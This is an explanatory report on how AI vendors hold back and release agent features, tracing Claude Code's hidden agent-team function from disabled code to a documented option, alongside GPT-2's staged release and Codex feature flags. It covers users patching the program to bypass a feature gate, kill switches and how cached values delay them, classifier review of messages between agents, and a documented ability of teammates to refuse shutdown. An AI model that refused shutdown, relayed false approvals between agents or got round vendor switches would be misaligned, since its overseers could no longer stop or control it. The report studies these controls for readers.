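# How AI vendors hold back, enable and disclose unreleased agent features

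## What a latent feature is and how staged release works

*Claude Code TeammateTool*, published in January 2026 by a developer posting as kieranklaassen, describes a complete but disabled function in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding assistant. The function lets several AI agents work as a team. It was in a program file already on users' machines, but two conditions in the code kept it off.

A latent feature is a function that the vendor has built into a product's code but that ordinary users cannot reach. A feature flag controls whether it runs. The vendor can set the flag when it builds the program or later from its own server, and sometimes the user can set it too. All kinds of software companies use flags to try out unfinished work and to control who gets it first. An AI agent reads files, runs commands and changes things on a computer with little supervision, so a flag can also control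 how much the agent can do by itself.

### Model and harness

An agent product consists of a model and a harness. The model is the trained network that takes in text and produces text. The harness is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory, permissions and a loop in which to act. *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right*, from the model-hosting company Hugging Face, gives the developers' shorthand as "Agent = Model + Harness". Anthropic divides its product the same way, with Claude Code as the harness and Claude as the model.

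The harness sends the model the user's request, along with standing instructions and any files it has loaded. The model returns either text or a request to use a tool, such as running a set of tests. The harness checks that request against the user's permission settings, runs the tests and sends the result back to the model, which then produces its next step. Without tools, the same model can only return text.

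An agent's abilities can therefore change when either its model or its harness changes. A vendor can put a stronger model into an old harness, or it can change the harness itself. On 1 July 2026, Anthropic shipped version 2.1.198 of Claude Code. Alders (2026) complained in his blog post *Claude Code* that the update let the agent carry on without human direction, with a timer of about 60 seconds starting once it had asked the user a question. This change to the harness altered how far the agent would go alone. Such changes also affect testing. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and model together, so a result for one pairing may not hold after an update to the harness.

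Agent teams are a harness function in this sense. A subagent is a helper agent that the main agent starts for one task. It has its own context window (the model's working memory for a session) and normally returns a summary to the main agent. An agent team is several agent sessions that work under one lead session, message one another and can share a task list. The distinction is now less sharp than these definitions suggest. According to Anthropic's *Orchestrate teams of Claude Code sessions*, subagents can also message each other if Claude named them when it started them.

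### Four situations that are easy to confuse

News of a "hidden" AI capability can refer to four different things, and an outsider can check each of them to a different degree.

The standard example of code that is present but switched off is the team function of January 2026. kieranklaassen found it by running a common utility that prints the readable text inside a compiled program. The output included thirteen named operations, among them creating a team, messaging a teammate and approving a plan, along with error messages and the names of settings. Such text is good evidence that a function exists, fair evidence of what it is for, and poor evidence of how well it works. kieranklaassen labelled the part of the post on possible uses as speculation.

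Outsiders usually have only the readable text to work from, because vendors scramble their code before they publish it. At the end of March 2026, Anthropic mistakenly shipped Claude Code with a source map, a file that reverses the scrambling. *Inside Claude Code* puts the exposed code at more than 512,000 lines. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), citing an Anthropic spokesperson, reports that it contained dozens of flags for capabilities that appear fully built but had not shipped. Two months before the leak, a commenter under kieranklaassen's post had reported reaching the team tools by patching the program on his own machine, although Anthropic's next updates kept breaking the patch. The Algorithmic Bridge's *Anthropic Accidentally Leaked the Secret Roadmap of Claude Code* is therefore too broad in claiming that readers could not turn such functions on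 themselves.

When a vendor sets a flag to "off" as it builds a program, its build tool can omit the code that the flag controls entirely. Staff then get a version that includes the code, while customers get one that doesn't. Internal deployment is the use of a model or feature by the vendor's own staff or systems, before or without a public release.

The evidence for an example here is thinner and comes from the same leak. The newsletter Natural 20 counted 44 flags and reported that some are set to false in the public version. Another newsletter, The AI Corner, listed internal tools that load only for Anthropic employees. Hindustan Times' *Claude Code leak explained* quoted the instructions of an "Undercover Mode", which forbid the agent to put Anthropic-internal information into its contributions to public software projects. Outside customers would have little use for such a rule, so the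 mode was probably meant for staff. These reports don't show whether the build tool had removed the code or only disabled it. If a vendor does remove the code, people can't find the feature by searching the public program and can learn of it only from a leak or from the vendor.

A **held-back ability** sits in the trained model rather than in disabled code, and safeguards (refusals, filters or access rules) keep it from most users. For example, an image generator may be able to make sexual images that its content filter blocks. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) notes that such filters may fail to distinguish sexual content from nonsexual nudity, so they can block harmless pictures too. An outsider who gets a refusal or an empty result can't tell whether the model is unable to do the task or is only prevented from doing it. People tend to find out by getting around the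 safeguard.

**Some functions are announced before they are finished.** Vendors often release them as a "research preview", meaning that they do not yet consider the function done. Anthropic uses this label for agent view, a single screen where Claude Code users start and watch background sessions. Outsiders can see the most in this case, because anyone can read the documentation, try the function and record where it fails. They still can't know how much the vendor will change the function or whether it will keep it. If a vendor announces a function but doesn't let users try it, the only evidence is the vendor's own statement.

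An undocumented feature can later become a documented one. Claude Code's team feature was undocumented code in January. By autumn, users could turn it on with a public setting, and Anthropic had a long manual page for it that listed known limitations.

### The steps of a staged release

Staged release means making a capability available in steps, to more people or with fewer limits each time. Agent features usually go to staff first, then to selected testers, then to users who choose to switch on a preview, and finally to everyone by default. Anthropic's products provide examples of most of these steps. Claude Code began with fast changes based on feedback from Anthropic employees and outside users. Agent teams were still at the opt-in step in November 2026, when Anthropic described them as experimental and off by default.

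Vendors can also take the last step in stages. Claude Code has an "auto mode", in which a separate model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, so most actions go ahead without the user being asked. In earlier versions, it was the starting mode only on certain subscription plans. From version 2.1.283, it became the starting mode for interactive sessions generally, both in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code. A vendor does not have to go through every step, and a feature can stay at one step indefinitely.

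### GPT-2 in 2019

Staged release came to AI with a language model, well before there were agent products. On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, which it had trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. The model could continue a prompt for paragraphs at a time. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explained that OpenAI was withholding the full model because people could use it to generate misleading news articles, impersonate others online, and automate abusive posts, spam and phishing. OpenAI released a much smaller version instead, calling this an experiment and admitting that it was not sure the decision was right. It knew other researchers could reproduce the work, but it hoped to limit how many could do so at first and to allow time for discussion.

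In May OpenAI named the method "staged release" and said it was meant to let people assess the models, discuss their consequences and evaluate the effects after each stage. The sizes below are in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. They follow OpenAI's later count, which replaced its original figures of 117, 345 and 762 million for the three smaller models.

| 2019 | Largest version open to everyone | What happened to the larger ones |
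|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | OpenAI kept them back |
| May | 355 million | OpenAI shared them with partners in AI and security |
| August | 774 million | Four research organisations studied the full model |
| November | 1.5 billion | None remained |

The partners' results influenced OpenAI's release decisions. In August OpenAI reported that 72% of one group of readers had judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, and said that such results made it more cautious. In November it reported that readers had rated the credibility of text from the 1.5-billion-parameter version at 6.91 out of 10, and text from the 774-million-parameter version at 6.72. Because the difference was small, OpenAI was more inclined to release the larger version, the last one it was still withholding.

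Detection went less well. In August, OpenAI wrote that a detector of machine-made text would probably need to be right at least 99.9% of the time to be useful. By November, its own detector caught about 95% of the largest model's output. OpenAI considered that too low for the detector to be used on its own, but released the model anyway, partly to help others work on detection. There was also less reason to wait, because more than five groups had told OpenAI by August that they had replicated GPT-2, and other developers released larger language models that autumn. OpenAI said it still kept to its schedule to give the field one complete test case.

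It is hard to tell from this test case whether staged release works. After nine months OpenAI reported "no strong evidence of misuse", though its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt the model to produce propaganda. The staging may have worked, the danger may have been small all along, or the misuse may have gone unnoticed. OpenAI conceded that it could not be aware of every threat. From the start, some researchers had seen the approach as a smart precaution and others as a publicity stunt, according to MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* (2019). The digital-rights group EFF left open whether withholding the model was correct, but thought OpenAI could have had a much better release strategy and objected to hints of danger without evidence.

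In a staged release, the developer usually picks the testers, and a tester who publishes something unflattering may fear being dropped from the next round. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) recommended independent audits during the release and a neutral board to decide who gets early access.

### Degrees of access, and what a vendor can take back

By 2023 staged release was one option among several. Solaiman, who had worked on GPT-2's release at OpenAI before she joined Hugging Face, arranged the options as a gradient with six levels, based on systems that developers had made public between 2018 and 2022:

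1. Fully closed: nobody outside the developer, or outside one group within it, can use the system, and the public may not know that it exists.
2. Gradual or staged access, as with GPT-2.
3. Hosted access: the model runs on the developer's servers and users reach it through a simple interface, as with the image generator Midjourney.
4. Cloud or API access: other programs can send requests to the model, as with GPT-3, GPT-2's successor.
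5. Downloadable: users can run the model on their own hardware, but the developer may withhold other parts, such as the training data.
6. Fully open: all the components are available, as with the language model BLOOM.

The more open a release is, the better outsiders can study the system and the less control the developer has over its use. Solaiman found that developers, especially large companies, had closed or limited their language models more often since GPT-2. A system's release level can also change by accident. Fortune (2026) reported in March on an upcoming Anthropic model, known internally as Mythos, after finding a draft blog post about it among close to 3,000 files that Anthropic had inadvertently made public.

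Solaiman designed the gradient for models and their components, and a latent feature in an agent product doesn't fit it neatly. Claude Code's harness runs on the user's computer, so the code for a disabled feature may be fully downloadable while the feature itself is closed to users. The model that the feature needs stays on a server.

This split determines what a vendor can undo. Each stage of GPT-2's release put a model's weights, the values of its parameters, on the internet. Nobody could recall the copies afterward, so staging controlled only the timing. A developer can lose control of the timing too if the weights leak. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers and planned to release the weights later, but somebody leaked them after 12 days. A developer that hosts its model can still revoke access, and a vendor can move an agent feature back a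 stage as well as forward if the feature depends on a hosted model or on a flag from the vendor's server.

Some withdrawals are small and come with an update. Version 2.1.234 of Claude Code, for example, removed a setting for teammates' default model, and the program now ignores the old value. Others happen because the program lacks a connection it needs. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists functions that need flags fetched from the vendor, including skills and plug-ins synchronised with a user's account. These functions stop working when a user turns off usage reporting, because this also stops the program from evaluating its flags.

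## How a feature is built, switched off and switched on

OpenAI develops its coding agent, Codex, as an open-source project, so outsiders can follow a feature from the first code merged into the shared project to general use. With Claude Code, they would have to piece together the same history from scrambled programs and a leak. The feature that lets Codex start subagents has already been through most of this process.

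### One feature, from merged code to general use

Codex has a central list of feature flags, each with a name, a stage and a default of on or off. OpenAI's *Aligned feature stage names with public feature maturity stages (#9929)*, a set of code changes, shows the subagent feature at an early point. Its flag was named "collab", was at the "under development" stage and was off by default. A comment in the code defines this stage as not ready for external use.

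OpenAI then moved the function to the experimental stage and listed it in a menu as "Subagents". It was still off by default, and in its documentation OpenAI told users to enable it from the menu or by adding a line to their configuration file. Finally, OpenAI's *Stabilize multi-agent feature flag (#14622)* set the stage to stable and the default to on with two new lines in the list of flags. This added the tools for starting, messaging and closing subagents to the standard set that Codex offers to a model. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) dated general availability to 16 March 2026, after several weeks of preview behind the flag.

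The function remains, but *Codex CLI Guide 2026* (Crosley, 2026) reports that OpenAI deprecated the flag in version 0.168.0 on 13 November. Anyone who still sets it gets a warning, and users now turn subagents off with a different setting. OpenAI's reference page still described the flag as stable and on by default.

OpenAI explains its labels to the public in OpenAI's *Feature Maturity*:

- **Under development:** not ready, and users should not use it.
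- **Experimental:** unstable, and OpenAI may change or remove it.
- **Beta:** complete in most respects and ready for broad testing.
- **Stable:** fully supported and safe for production work.

The code has no beta stage and adds "deprecated" and "removed" at the end. Before OpenAI aligned the two sets of terms, features marked "beta" in the code were shown to users as "experimental", and vice versa.

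A function's label describes how finished it is, while its default setting determines whether it runs, and the two don't always match. *Codex CLI Feature Flags in v0.135* (Vaughan, 2026) lists several functions that were stable but off in May 2026. One of them, "undo", reverses the agent's file changes, which Vaughan explains can confuse the agent because its conversation still refers to those changes. Conversely, Crosley reports that a function for interrupting the model's response with new input has been on by default since version 0.162.0, although its flag is still marked as under development.

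### The kinds of switch

Users can control most Codex flags, including those for unfinished features. The spring 2026 code lets a user enable any listed flag by name. If the feature is still under development, Codex warns that it is incomplete "and may behave unpredictably". Claude Code relies more on switches that its users can't change.

Anthropic handles **build-time flags** in Claude Code with a build tool called Bun. According to Bun's documentation, the tool replaces each flag check with "true" or "false". Code that follows a "false" can never run, so Bun deletes it. yitianlian's *How Anthropic Hides Features in Plain Sight*, an analysis of the leaked source, found that Anthropic usually puts the instruction to load a group of files inside the check, so the whole group disappears from the public program. The leak still exposed this code because the source map contained the files as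 they were before the deletions.

With a **server-side flag**, the code stays in the program, but the vendor's server controls whether it runs. Medina's *Feature Flags & Hidden Commands* identifies the service behind Claude Code's flags as GrowthBook and describes its uses as gradual rollouts and A/B tests, in which different users get different versions so the vendor can compare them. A command-line program would feel slow if it waited for the server at every check, so it saves the flag values. yitianlian describes one routine that returns the saved value even if it is out of date, and another that returns it while fetching a new one in the background.

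**Account, plan and staff checks** depend on who the user is. Anthropic's leaked code checks in more than 291 places whether the user is an employee, by yitianlian's count. The build tool has already filled in the answer, so a customer can't pass the check by changing a setting. A few other checks happen while the program runs and require a sign-in through Anthropic's own staff system. As an example of a plan check, OpenAI notes in its Codex manual that people who connect with an API key, which bills them by use, get no cloud-based features and receive some new models later.

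**User settings** are the easiest to change, but other people can sometimes change them too. A software project can include its own Codex settings, but according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*, Codex loads them only if the user has marked the project as trusted. Otherwise, downloaded code could alter the agent's behaviour. Vaughan adds that a company's administrator can fix a flag centrally so that neither the user's configuration file nor a command-line option can override it.

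| Switch | Who can change it | How fast | What remains in the shipped program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build-time flag | The vendor | With the next version, once the user installs it | Nothing, if the build tool deletes the code |
| Server-side flag | The vendor | When the program next refreshes its saved answers | The code and usually the flag's name, but not the vendor's rule for who gets the function |
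| Account, plan or staff check | The vendor; a customer can change plan and an administrator can grant access | Often at the next sign-in | The code, if the check runs on the user's machine; perhaps nothing, if it runs on the server |
| User setting | The user, or an administrator who locks it | At once or after a restart | The code and the setting's name, often with public documentation |

### The gate in Claude Code 2.1.19

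The hidden team function was still in the public program, so the build tool had not deleted it. According to kieranklaassen, the function was controlled by two checks, `I9() && qFB()`. The names are meaningless because the code was scrambled. `&&` means "and", so both checks had to return "true" before the function would run.

A commenter under the analysis had Claude examine the program further and identified the two conditions as an environment variable, which is a setting that users make on their own machine before starting the program, and a flag on Anthropic's servers. This comes from a single AI-assisted reading of scrambled code, but it is plausible, since yitianlian later found a server-side flag for "agent swarms" in the leaked source.

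Requiring both a server flag and a local setting lets the vendor decide who may use a feature and lets each of those people decide whether to use it. A server flag alone would turn the feature on for everyone the vendor selects, whether they want it or not, while a local setting alone would let anyone who learns its name use the feature. Codex similarly requires users to enable a flag and sign in with a ChatGPT account before they can use its "apps" feature, which connects the agent to outside services.

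Users nevertheless got around Claude Code's gate, and later versions added more checks. The gate was weak because the program enforcing it ran on the user's computer, where the code for running a team was also stored. Anthropic's server only sent a "yes" or "no", and the program acted on it. Someone who can alter the program can make it ignore the answer, however well the vendor protects the server. More checks of the same kind can delay use but don't secure the function.

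A vendor can withhold a function much more reliably if an essential part of it runs on the vendor's own server. Modifying a local copy of Codex doesn't give a user the cloud machine that runs a cloud task, or the weights of a model that OpenAI hosts. The team function was an intermediate case because its coordination code ran locally but its agents used a hosted model. Anthropic could in principle have refused the agents' requests to that model if it could distinguish them from ordinary requests or was willing to block the account.

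### Gradual rollout and emergency switch-off

A server-side flag can also turn a function on for only a percentage of users. A common method converts each user's account number into a fixed number from 0 to 99. At a setting of 5%, users with the numbers 0 to 4 get the function. When the vendor raises the setting to 20%, those with 5 to 19 get it too, and nobody loses access. openedclaude, another analysis of Claude Code, reports that Anthropic can similarly set what percentage of each type of usage event the program records, from 0% to 100%, without changing the code.

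A feature can pass through several of these switches on its way from staff to the public. zhanghandong, who wrote a long technical guide to Claude Code, describes this process for instructions that correct a particular model's weaknesses. Anthropic first includes the instructions only in the staff build, then tests them on some outside users. When it launches the next model, it reconsiders them and may extend them to everyone or drop them because the new model no longer needs them.

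A gradual rollout limits how many people a fault can reach, but the vendor may still not notice it. If a fault occurs in one session in 10,000, a trial of 1,000 sessions has only about a 10% chance of including a failure. A slight decline in overall performance is also hard to detect, because an agent's results vary from run to run.

Vendors can use the same flags to switch a function off in an emergency. yitianlian calls the server flag for agent swarms a "killswitch". If the flag's value is "false", the program exits the function before it does anything. The code appears to use "false" as the fallback when it receives no value. This is the cautious choice, but a copy of the program with a saved "true" may keep running the function until it refreshes. Switching off a function doesn't reverse anything that agents have already done, such as deleting a file.

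Some companies now sell faster and broader controls for AI agents. Help Net Security's *LaunchDarkly adds real-time controls for AI agents in production* describes LaunchDarkly's AgentControl, which lets a company change an agent's behaviour, send its requests to a different model or trigger a fallback while the agent is running. LaunchDarkly claims that changes arrive in under 200 milliseconds, fast enough to act before a customer sees a bad response. That figure doesn't include the time a person or an automatic monitor takes to notice that the agent is misbehaving.

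### Why the counts of Claude Code's flags differ

After the leak, analysts published very different totals for Claude Code's hidden features, but these totals measure different things. *Inside Claude Code's leaked source*, daily.dev's summary of an article in The New Stack, gives 44 build-time flags, while zhanghandong's *The Unreleased Feature Pipeline* gives 89. yitianlian also gives 89 and adds more than 500 server-side flags.

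| Count | What it covers | Who reports it |
|---|---|---|
| 44 | Build-time flags for functions described as finished but unreleased | daily.dev, The AI Corner |
| 89 | Build-time flags for anything not open to all users | yitianlian, zhanghandong |
| Over 291 | Places in the code that check for a staff build | yitianlian |
| Over 500 | Server-side flags | yitianlian |

The narrower definition probably explains most of the gap between 44 and 89. It also requires judging whether a function is finished, which is difficult from code alone. The AI Corner, for example, lists 44 hidden features in its summary line, 20 of them unshipped, but its text describes all 44 as not yet shipped. The figure of 291 is a count of places in the code, and one feature can account for dozens of them. Server-side flags include experiments and kill switches for functions that are already public.

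Therefore, none of the totals is a count of products waiting for release. In *Claude Code's Secret Features*, yitianlian also claims more than 24 major hidden systems, but the list includes subscription tiers and controls for company-managed devices, which are ordinary parts of a commercial product. It also includes agent swarms with a leader and teammates, apparently the function Anthropic had released as agent teams in February.

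A raw total of feature flags means little, even for Codex, where all the code is public. OpenAI's list from spring 2026 has 52 flags, of which 24 were under development and 11 were marked "removed". The removed flags no longer did anything, but OpenAI kept them so that old configuration files would still load. In May, Vaughan counted the flags in OpenAI's documentation and found 17. By late November, Crosley had counted 226.

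### Why vendors use flags

Unfinished work is the most common reason for a flag in Codex's list. Developers can merge a function in small pieces and leave it off until it is complete, so they don't have to maintain a separate version of the program for months. Flags also make testing easier. Codex records in its usage data which flags a user has changed from the default, so OpenAI can see how many people have turned a function on or off.

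Cost is another reason to make a function optional. According to its menu entry, one experimental Codex function sends the agent's riskier requests, such as requests to leave its protected environment, to a second agent for review. The entry includes a warning that this can use far more tokens (the units of text by which vendors measure and charge for model use), because a subagent runs for every request. The function also serves a safety purpose, so a flag can hold back a safeguard as well as a new capability. OpenAI's manual doesn't give a reason why some users wait longer for new models, but limited computing capacity would explain it.

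Vendors also present emergency control as a safety measure. LaunchDarkly's chief technology officer, Cameron Etezadi, cites unpredictable outputs and the inability to intervene fast enough as problems that runtime control can solve. For most individual flags, though, vendors give no public reason. An analyst who finds a disabled function in the code usually can't tell whether the vendor considers it dangerous, expensive or just incomplete.

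### How flags go wrong

Developers can easily add a flag and then forget to remove it. Each flag leaves at least two paths through the program, and developers have to maintain both until someone removes the flag. Removing old flags is tedious, so companies give the work to agents. In its announcement of Codex's general availability, OpenAI reports that the grocery-delivery company Instacart uses Codex to remove dead code and expired experiments.

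Combinations of flags are harder to manage. Ten independent flags allow 1,024 combinations, and the 41 in OpenAI's spring list that still did something would allow about 2.2 trillion if they were all independent. But some flags affect others. Turning on one Codex function that creates agent jobs from a table also turned on the subagent function, even if the user had turned it off. Settings can also be incompatible with older versions of a program. Trellis, a tool that writes Codex configuration files, had included a detailed setting for the second version of the subagent function. Codex 0.131 accepted it, but older versions rejected the whole file and wouldn't start, according to Trellis' *v0.6.0 beta.21*.

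A more serious failure in Claude Code began on 26 March 2026, when Anthropic introduced a change meant to clear old reasoning once from a session that had been idle for more than an hour. Willison recounts that a bug repeated the clearing at every later turn. Claude kept working, but with less and less of the reasoning behind its earlier choices, and users' allowances ran out faster. According to Anthropic, two unrelated experiments made the bug hard to reproduce. One ran on the server and only for staff. The other changed how the program displayed the model's reasoning, which hid the bug in most command-line sessions, so Anthropic missed it even when testing the public build.

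This was one of three faults in Claude Code in those weeks. InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic's staff caught none of them through internal use, partly because they were running different builds from the public, and that the company's tests were too narrow to detect a 3% drop in quality. Anthropic promised to put more employees on the exact public builds, test changes to the standing instructions more widely, and add gradual rollouts and waiting periods.

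Users couldn't easily tell what had changed. According to LeadDev, the first fault shipped in early March and Anthropic's explanation came about seven weeks later. InfoQ reports that Stella Laurenzo had meanwhile analysed 6,852 session files and found that Claude was doing less research before editing code. Anthropic's account does not confirm all of her claims, but the symptoms match closely. y-agent's *Transparency & Trust* objects more generally that flags fetched from a remote server can change an agent's behaviour without the user's knowledge.

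An ordinary update can include an unannounced change. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI released version 0.169.1 of Codex with a note that there were no verified highlights. Crosley compared the files and found that the update had changed the default model to GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI's release notes first listed that model three days later, under version 0.171.0.

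## How Claude Code's agent teams went from hidden code to a documented option

On 23 January 2026, kieranklaassen published an analysis of the hidden team function in Claude Code version 2.1.19. Anthropic offered the function to users as "agent teams" thirteen days later, on 5 February.

### What the program contained in January

Anthropic had already released one part of the feature, a new task management system with dependency tracking, which lets one task wait for another to finish. Anthropic's *Changelog* lists this system under 22 January. The entry for version 2.1.19, a day later, includes a setting for keeping the old task system but does not mention TeammateTool, the hidden function in the code.

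The thirteen operations that kieranklaassen found under that name fall into five groups:

- **Membership:** create a team, list the existing teams, ask to join one, and accept or decline such a request.
- **Messages:** write to one teammate or broadcast to all of them.
- **Plans:** approve a teammate's plan or reject it with feedback.
- **Shutdown:** ask a teammate to stop, agree to stop, or refuse and keep working.
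- **Clean-up:** remove the team's folders.

According to the post, each team had a folder with a configuration file and a subfolder for messages, while its tasks were numbered files in a second folder. Teammates could run in split panes of iTerm2, a terminal program for the Mac; in windows of tmux, a tool for running several terminal sessions at once; or inside the lead's own process, with no window. The error messages also showed some of the rules. For example, an agent had to name a team or create one before it could start a teammate.

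In the part labelled as speculation, kieranklaassen describes eight possible uses. In one, three workers split up 47 pieces of code to rewrite by taking tasks from a shared list. In another, a team checks a new version of a website before and after launch and reverses the launch if something breaks. This part also has a table of how the system handles failures, including a five-minute timeout that frees a crashed agent's task and a limit on the number of agents in a team. kieranklaassen worded the table as fact, but none of the program text quoted in the post supports it. A reader who missed the label could easily mistake the table for part of the discovery.

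### The release on 5 February

Anthropic was still changing the conditions for access at the end of January. On 29 January, the commenter who had patched the program to reach the team tools reported that it now also checked whether subscribers, even those on the Max plan, had turned on extra usage.

Anthropic released the public version a week later in Claude Code 2.1.32, on the same day as a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. In the release notes, it called agent teams a research preview, warned that they used many tokens and gave the setting that turned them on. In the launch announcement, which was mostly about the model, Anthropic included a few sentences on teams and recommended them for jobs that split into independent parts and consist mainly of reading, such as reviewing a codebase.

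In *Claude Code Swarms*, the software writer Osmani (2026) described the first public design that same day and linked it to the earlier discoveries in the program file. That design included TeammateTool, the inboxes and the tmux panes. A user could require teammates to submit plans for the lead to approve or send back, and could give the lead criteria, such as approving only plans that included tests. A "delegate mode" stopped the lead from editing code, because leads tended to start doing the work themselves. When the job was done, the user had to tell the lead to clean up the team before it could start another.

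The first version had faults that nobody could have found by reading the text in the January program. On 6 February Anthropic fixed a bug that stopped teammates in tmux from sending and receiving messages, and a crash that occurred when the teams setting changed. Later that month it fixed teams for customers who use Claude through the cloud services Bedrock, Vertex and Foundry. On 5 March it fixed a bug that let teammates start teammates of their own. Osmani had described the ban on nested teams as deliberate, partly to prevent runaway costs and the loss of human oversight. At least some versions therefore failed to enforce a limit intended partly for safety.

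### How a team works now

Anthropic's documentation of October 2026 describes the following process:

1. The user sets the variable `CLAUDE_CODE_EXPERIMENTAL_AGENT_TEAMS` to 1 and opens an interactive session. Claude Code creates a configuration file and a task list for that session's team. Sessions that run from a script, with nobody at the terminal, can't start teammates.
2. The user describes the job and, if they wish, the teammates they want. The main session acts as the lead and starts each teammate as a separate Claude Code session. A teammate loads the project's standing instructions, tools and skills, and gets a prompt from the lead. It doesn't get the lead's conversation, so the prompt has to contain whatever else it needs to know.
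3. The lead divides the job into tasks, which are pending, in progress or completed. If a task depends on others, no agent can claim it until those are complete. Claude Code then unblocks it automatically.
4. The lead assigns tasks, or a teammate that has finished one takes the next that is free. Two teammates may try to take the same task at the same moment, so Claude Code locks the file while one of them claims it.
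5. Agents write to each other by name. Each agent's mailbox is a file on the user's computer. Claude Code adds the message to the recipient's file and delivers it without the recipient having to check. If it can't write to the file, perhaps because the disk is full, the sender gets an error.
6. A teammate that finishes notifies the lead and includes its final answer. The lead can ask it to shut down, and the teammate either exits or refuses and explains why. When the session ends, Claude Code deletes the team's configuration but keeps the task list in case the user resumes the session.

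Some agents don't have the tools for the shared task list. They coordinate through messages alone.

In one of Anthropic's examples, the user asks for three teammates to review a pull request, which is a set of proposed changes to a program. One teammate looks at security, one at performance and one at test coverage. Anthropic says it splits the work this way because a single reviewer tends to drift towards one type of problem.

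Suppose the pull request adds a page where customers can download their invoices. The lead creates three tasks that don't depend on each other, so all three reviewers start at once. The security reviewer notices that the page checks whether a customer is logged in but not whether the invoice belongs to that customer. The performance reviewer finds that the page loads every invoice to show one. The test reviewer asks to run the existing tests, and the request appears in the lead's session, where the user approves it.

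The security reviewer then messages the test reviewer to ask whether any test has one customer try to open another's invoice, and learns that none does. All three reviewers send their findings to the lead, which can present the missing check and the missing test as one problem in a single report. If the reviewers had been subagents that only reported back, the lead would have had to connect the two itself.

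A review also avoids one of the main hazards of teams. Anthropic warns that two teammates editing the same file will overwrite each other's work, but reviewers only need to read the code.

### The hidden design compared with the documented one

| | Hidden code, January | First release, February | Documentation, October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forming a team | An agent creates a team, and other agents can find it and ask to join | The lead creates a team and starts its teammates, one team at a time | Claude Code sets up exactly one team per session, and the lead starts the teammates |
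| Messages | To one teammate or to all | Directly between agents | To one recipient at a time |
| Plans | The leader approves or rejects them | The lead approves or rejects them, using the user's criteria if there are any | Claude Code approves them on arrival, and the lead doesn't review them |
| Clean-up | A separate operation | The user asks the lead to do it | Automatic when the session ends |

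kieranklaassen's list of operations was a good guide to the parts of the product. The lead, the shared tasks, the mailboxes kept as files, the three ways of running teammates and the right to refuse a shutdown all survived. Even some of the speculation held up. The imagined code review in the January post had four reviewers, three of whom covered security, performance and tests, the same subjects as in Anthropic's example. The fourth checked the conventions of Rails, a framework for building websites. The supposed cap on team size did not hold up, at least for the current version. Anthropic sets no hard limit and suggests starting with three to five teammates.

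The list was a much weaker guide to who decides what. In January, the names "approve plan" and "reject plan" suggested that the lead would check a teammate's plan before any work began. That was true in February, but by October Anthropic had made approval automatic, though teammates still submitted plans. Such a change needs little new code, yet it removes a review that a user may be counting on. Operation names can't show whether a vendor will keep a rule like this, and the vendor can change it as easily after release as before.

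The comparison is limited because it sets operation names from a program against a user manual. If the manual doesn't mention joining a team, Anthropic may have removed that operation or just not described it. However, the manual explicitly states that a session has exactly one team and that an agent must send each teammate a message to reach everyone.

### Controls on a team

Teammates start with the lead's permission mode, which determines what an agent may do without asking. If the user has told the lead to skip all permission checks, every teammate skips them too. A user can change one teammate's mode after it starts but can't choose different modes for teammates beforehand. When a teammate needs permission, the request appears in the lead's session for the user to answer.

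The only exception to this inheritance is "dontAsk", a mode in which an agent can use only the tools that the user has approved in advance. On 6 November Anthropic added a setting that partly fills the gap by denying any action that would otherwise wait for the user's permission. It applies to the main session, teammates and subagents.

Claude Code also labels messages between agents as coming from another Claude session, not from the user. Without this label, one agent could write that the user had agreed to something, and the next agent might believe it. Under Anthropic's rules, a teammate can't approve a permission request or give consent for the user, and a teammate that was denied an action can't get around the denial by passing the request to another teammate.

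In auto mode, the classifier that reviews the agents' actions also reviews every message between agents and can block it before delivery. It treats any claim of approval that one agent relays to another as untrusted. Auto mode first appeared as a research preview in late March, so this control is newer than agent teams.

These controls matter more now that nobody reviews the plans. A teammate that plans first can only read files until its plan is ready, but automatic approval then lets it start work. After that, the protection comes from permission checks on individual edits and commands. A user who has approved many commands in advance, as Anthropic suggests for reducing interruptions, may see few of these checks.

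Users can also add their own checks. Claude Code can run a user's script when an agent creates a task, marks one as complete or is about to go idle. The script can block the task's creation or completion, or send the idling agent back to work, for example because the tests still fail.

### Documented limits

When agent teams are on, Claude can form a team without the user asking for one. Claude sometimes names a subagent so that it can send the subagent messages later. If the lead agent does this while teams are on, the subagent generally starts as a teammate instead, and Claude Code doesn't ask the user to confirm. Someone who turned teams on for a single code review may therefore get them in later, unrelated work and use more tokens.

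Setting the variable to 0 in the user's own settings usually stops this and takes effect without a new session. But Anthropic notes that some other settings take priority, including project settings and those an organisation manages for its staff. Either can turn teams back on.

Agent teams also have coordination problems. Teammates sometimes fail to mark a task as completed, which blocks every task that depends on it until somebody corrects the list. They may stop after an error instead of recovering. The lead may declare the job finished too early, or start doing the work itself while its teammates are still busy. For most of these problems, Anthropic advises users to step in and tell the agents what to do, and it recommends against leaving a team unattended for too long.

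A team's structure is also rigid. Teammates can't start their own teammates or take over as lead. If a user resumes an earlier session, teammates that ran inside the lead's process don't come back, and the lead may try to message agents that no longer exist. Shutdown can be slow because a teammate first finishes its current request or command. This delay matters in an emergency, but a user can also interrupt or stop an individual teammate directly from the list of agents.

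### More agents outside the teams

Anthropic spent much of 2026 adding other ways for agents to work together. Anthropic's *What's new*, a weekly summary of Claude Code features, gives the main dates:

- **Late May:** "dynamic workflows", in which Claude writes a script that coordinates dozens to hundreds of subagents.
- **June:** subagents that start subagents of their own, with a limit of five levels for chains that run in the background.
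- **Around the start of July:** subagents that run in the background by default, so the main agent keeps working in the meantime.
- **August:** messages between separate sessions on macOS and Linux, so that Claude can pass a finding from one to another. A week later, Anthropic turned on "fork mode" by default in interactive sessions. It lets Claude give a side task to a subagent that inherits the whole conversation.

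The June change limits depth, not the number of agents. If every agent started three helpers, five levels would contain 363 subagents. Agent teams still have the stricter rule, since only the lead can add teammates, but an organisation that leaves teams off can still end up with many layers of agents.

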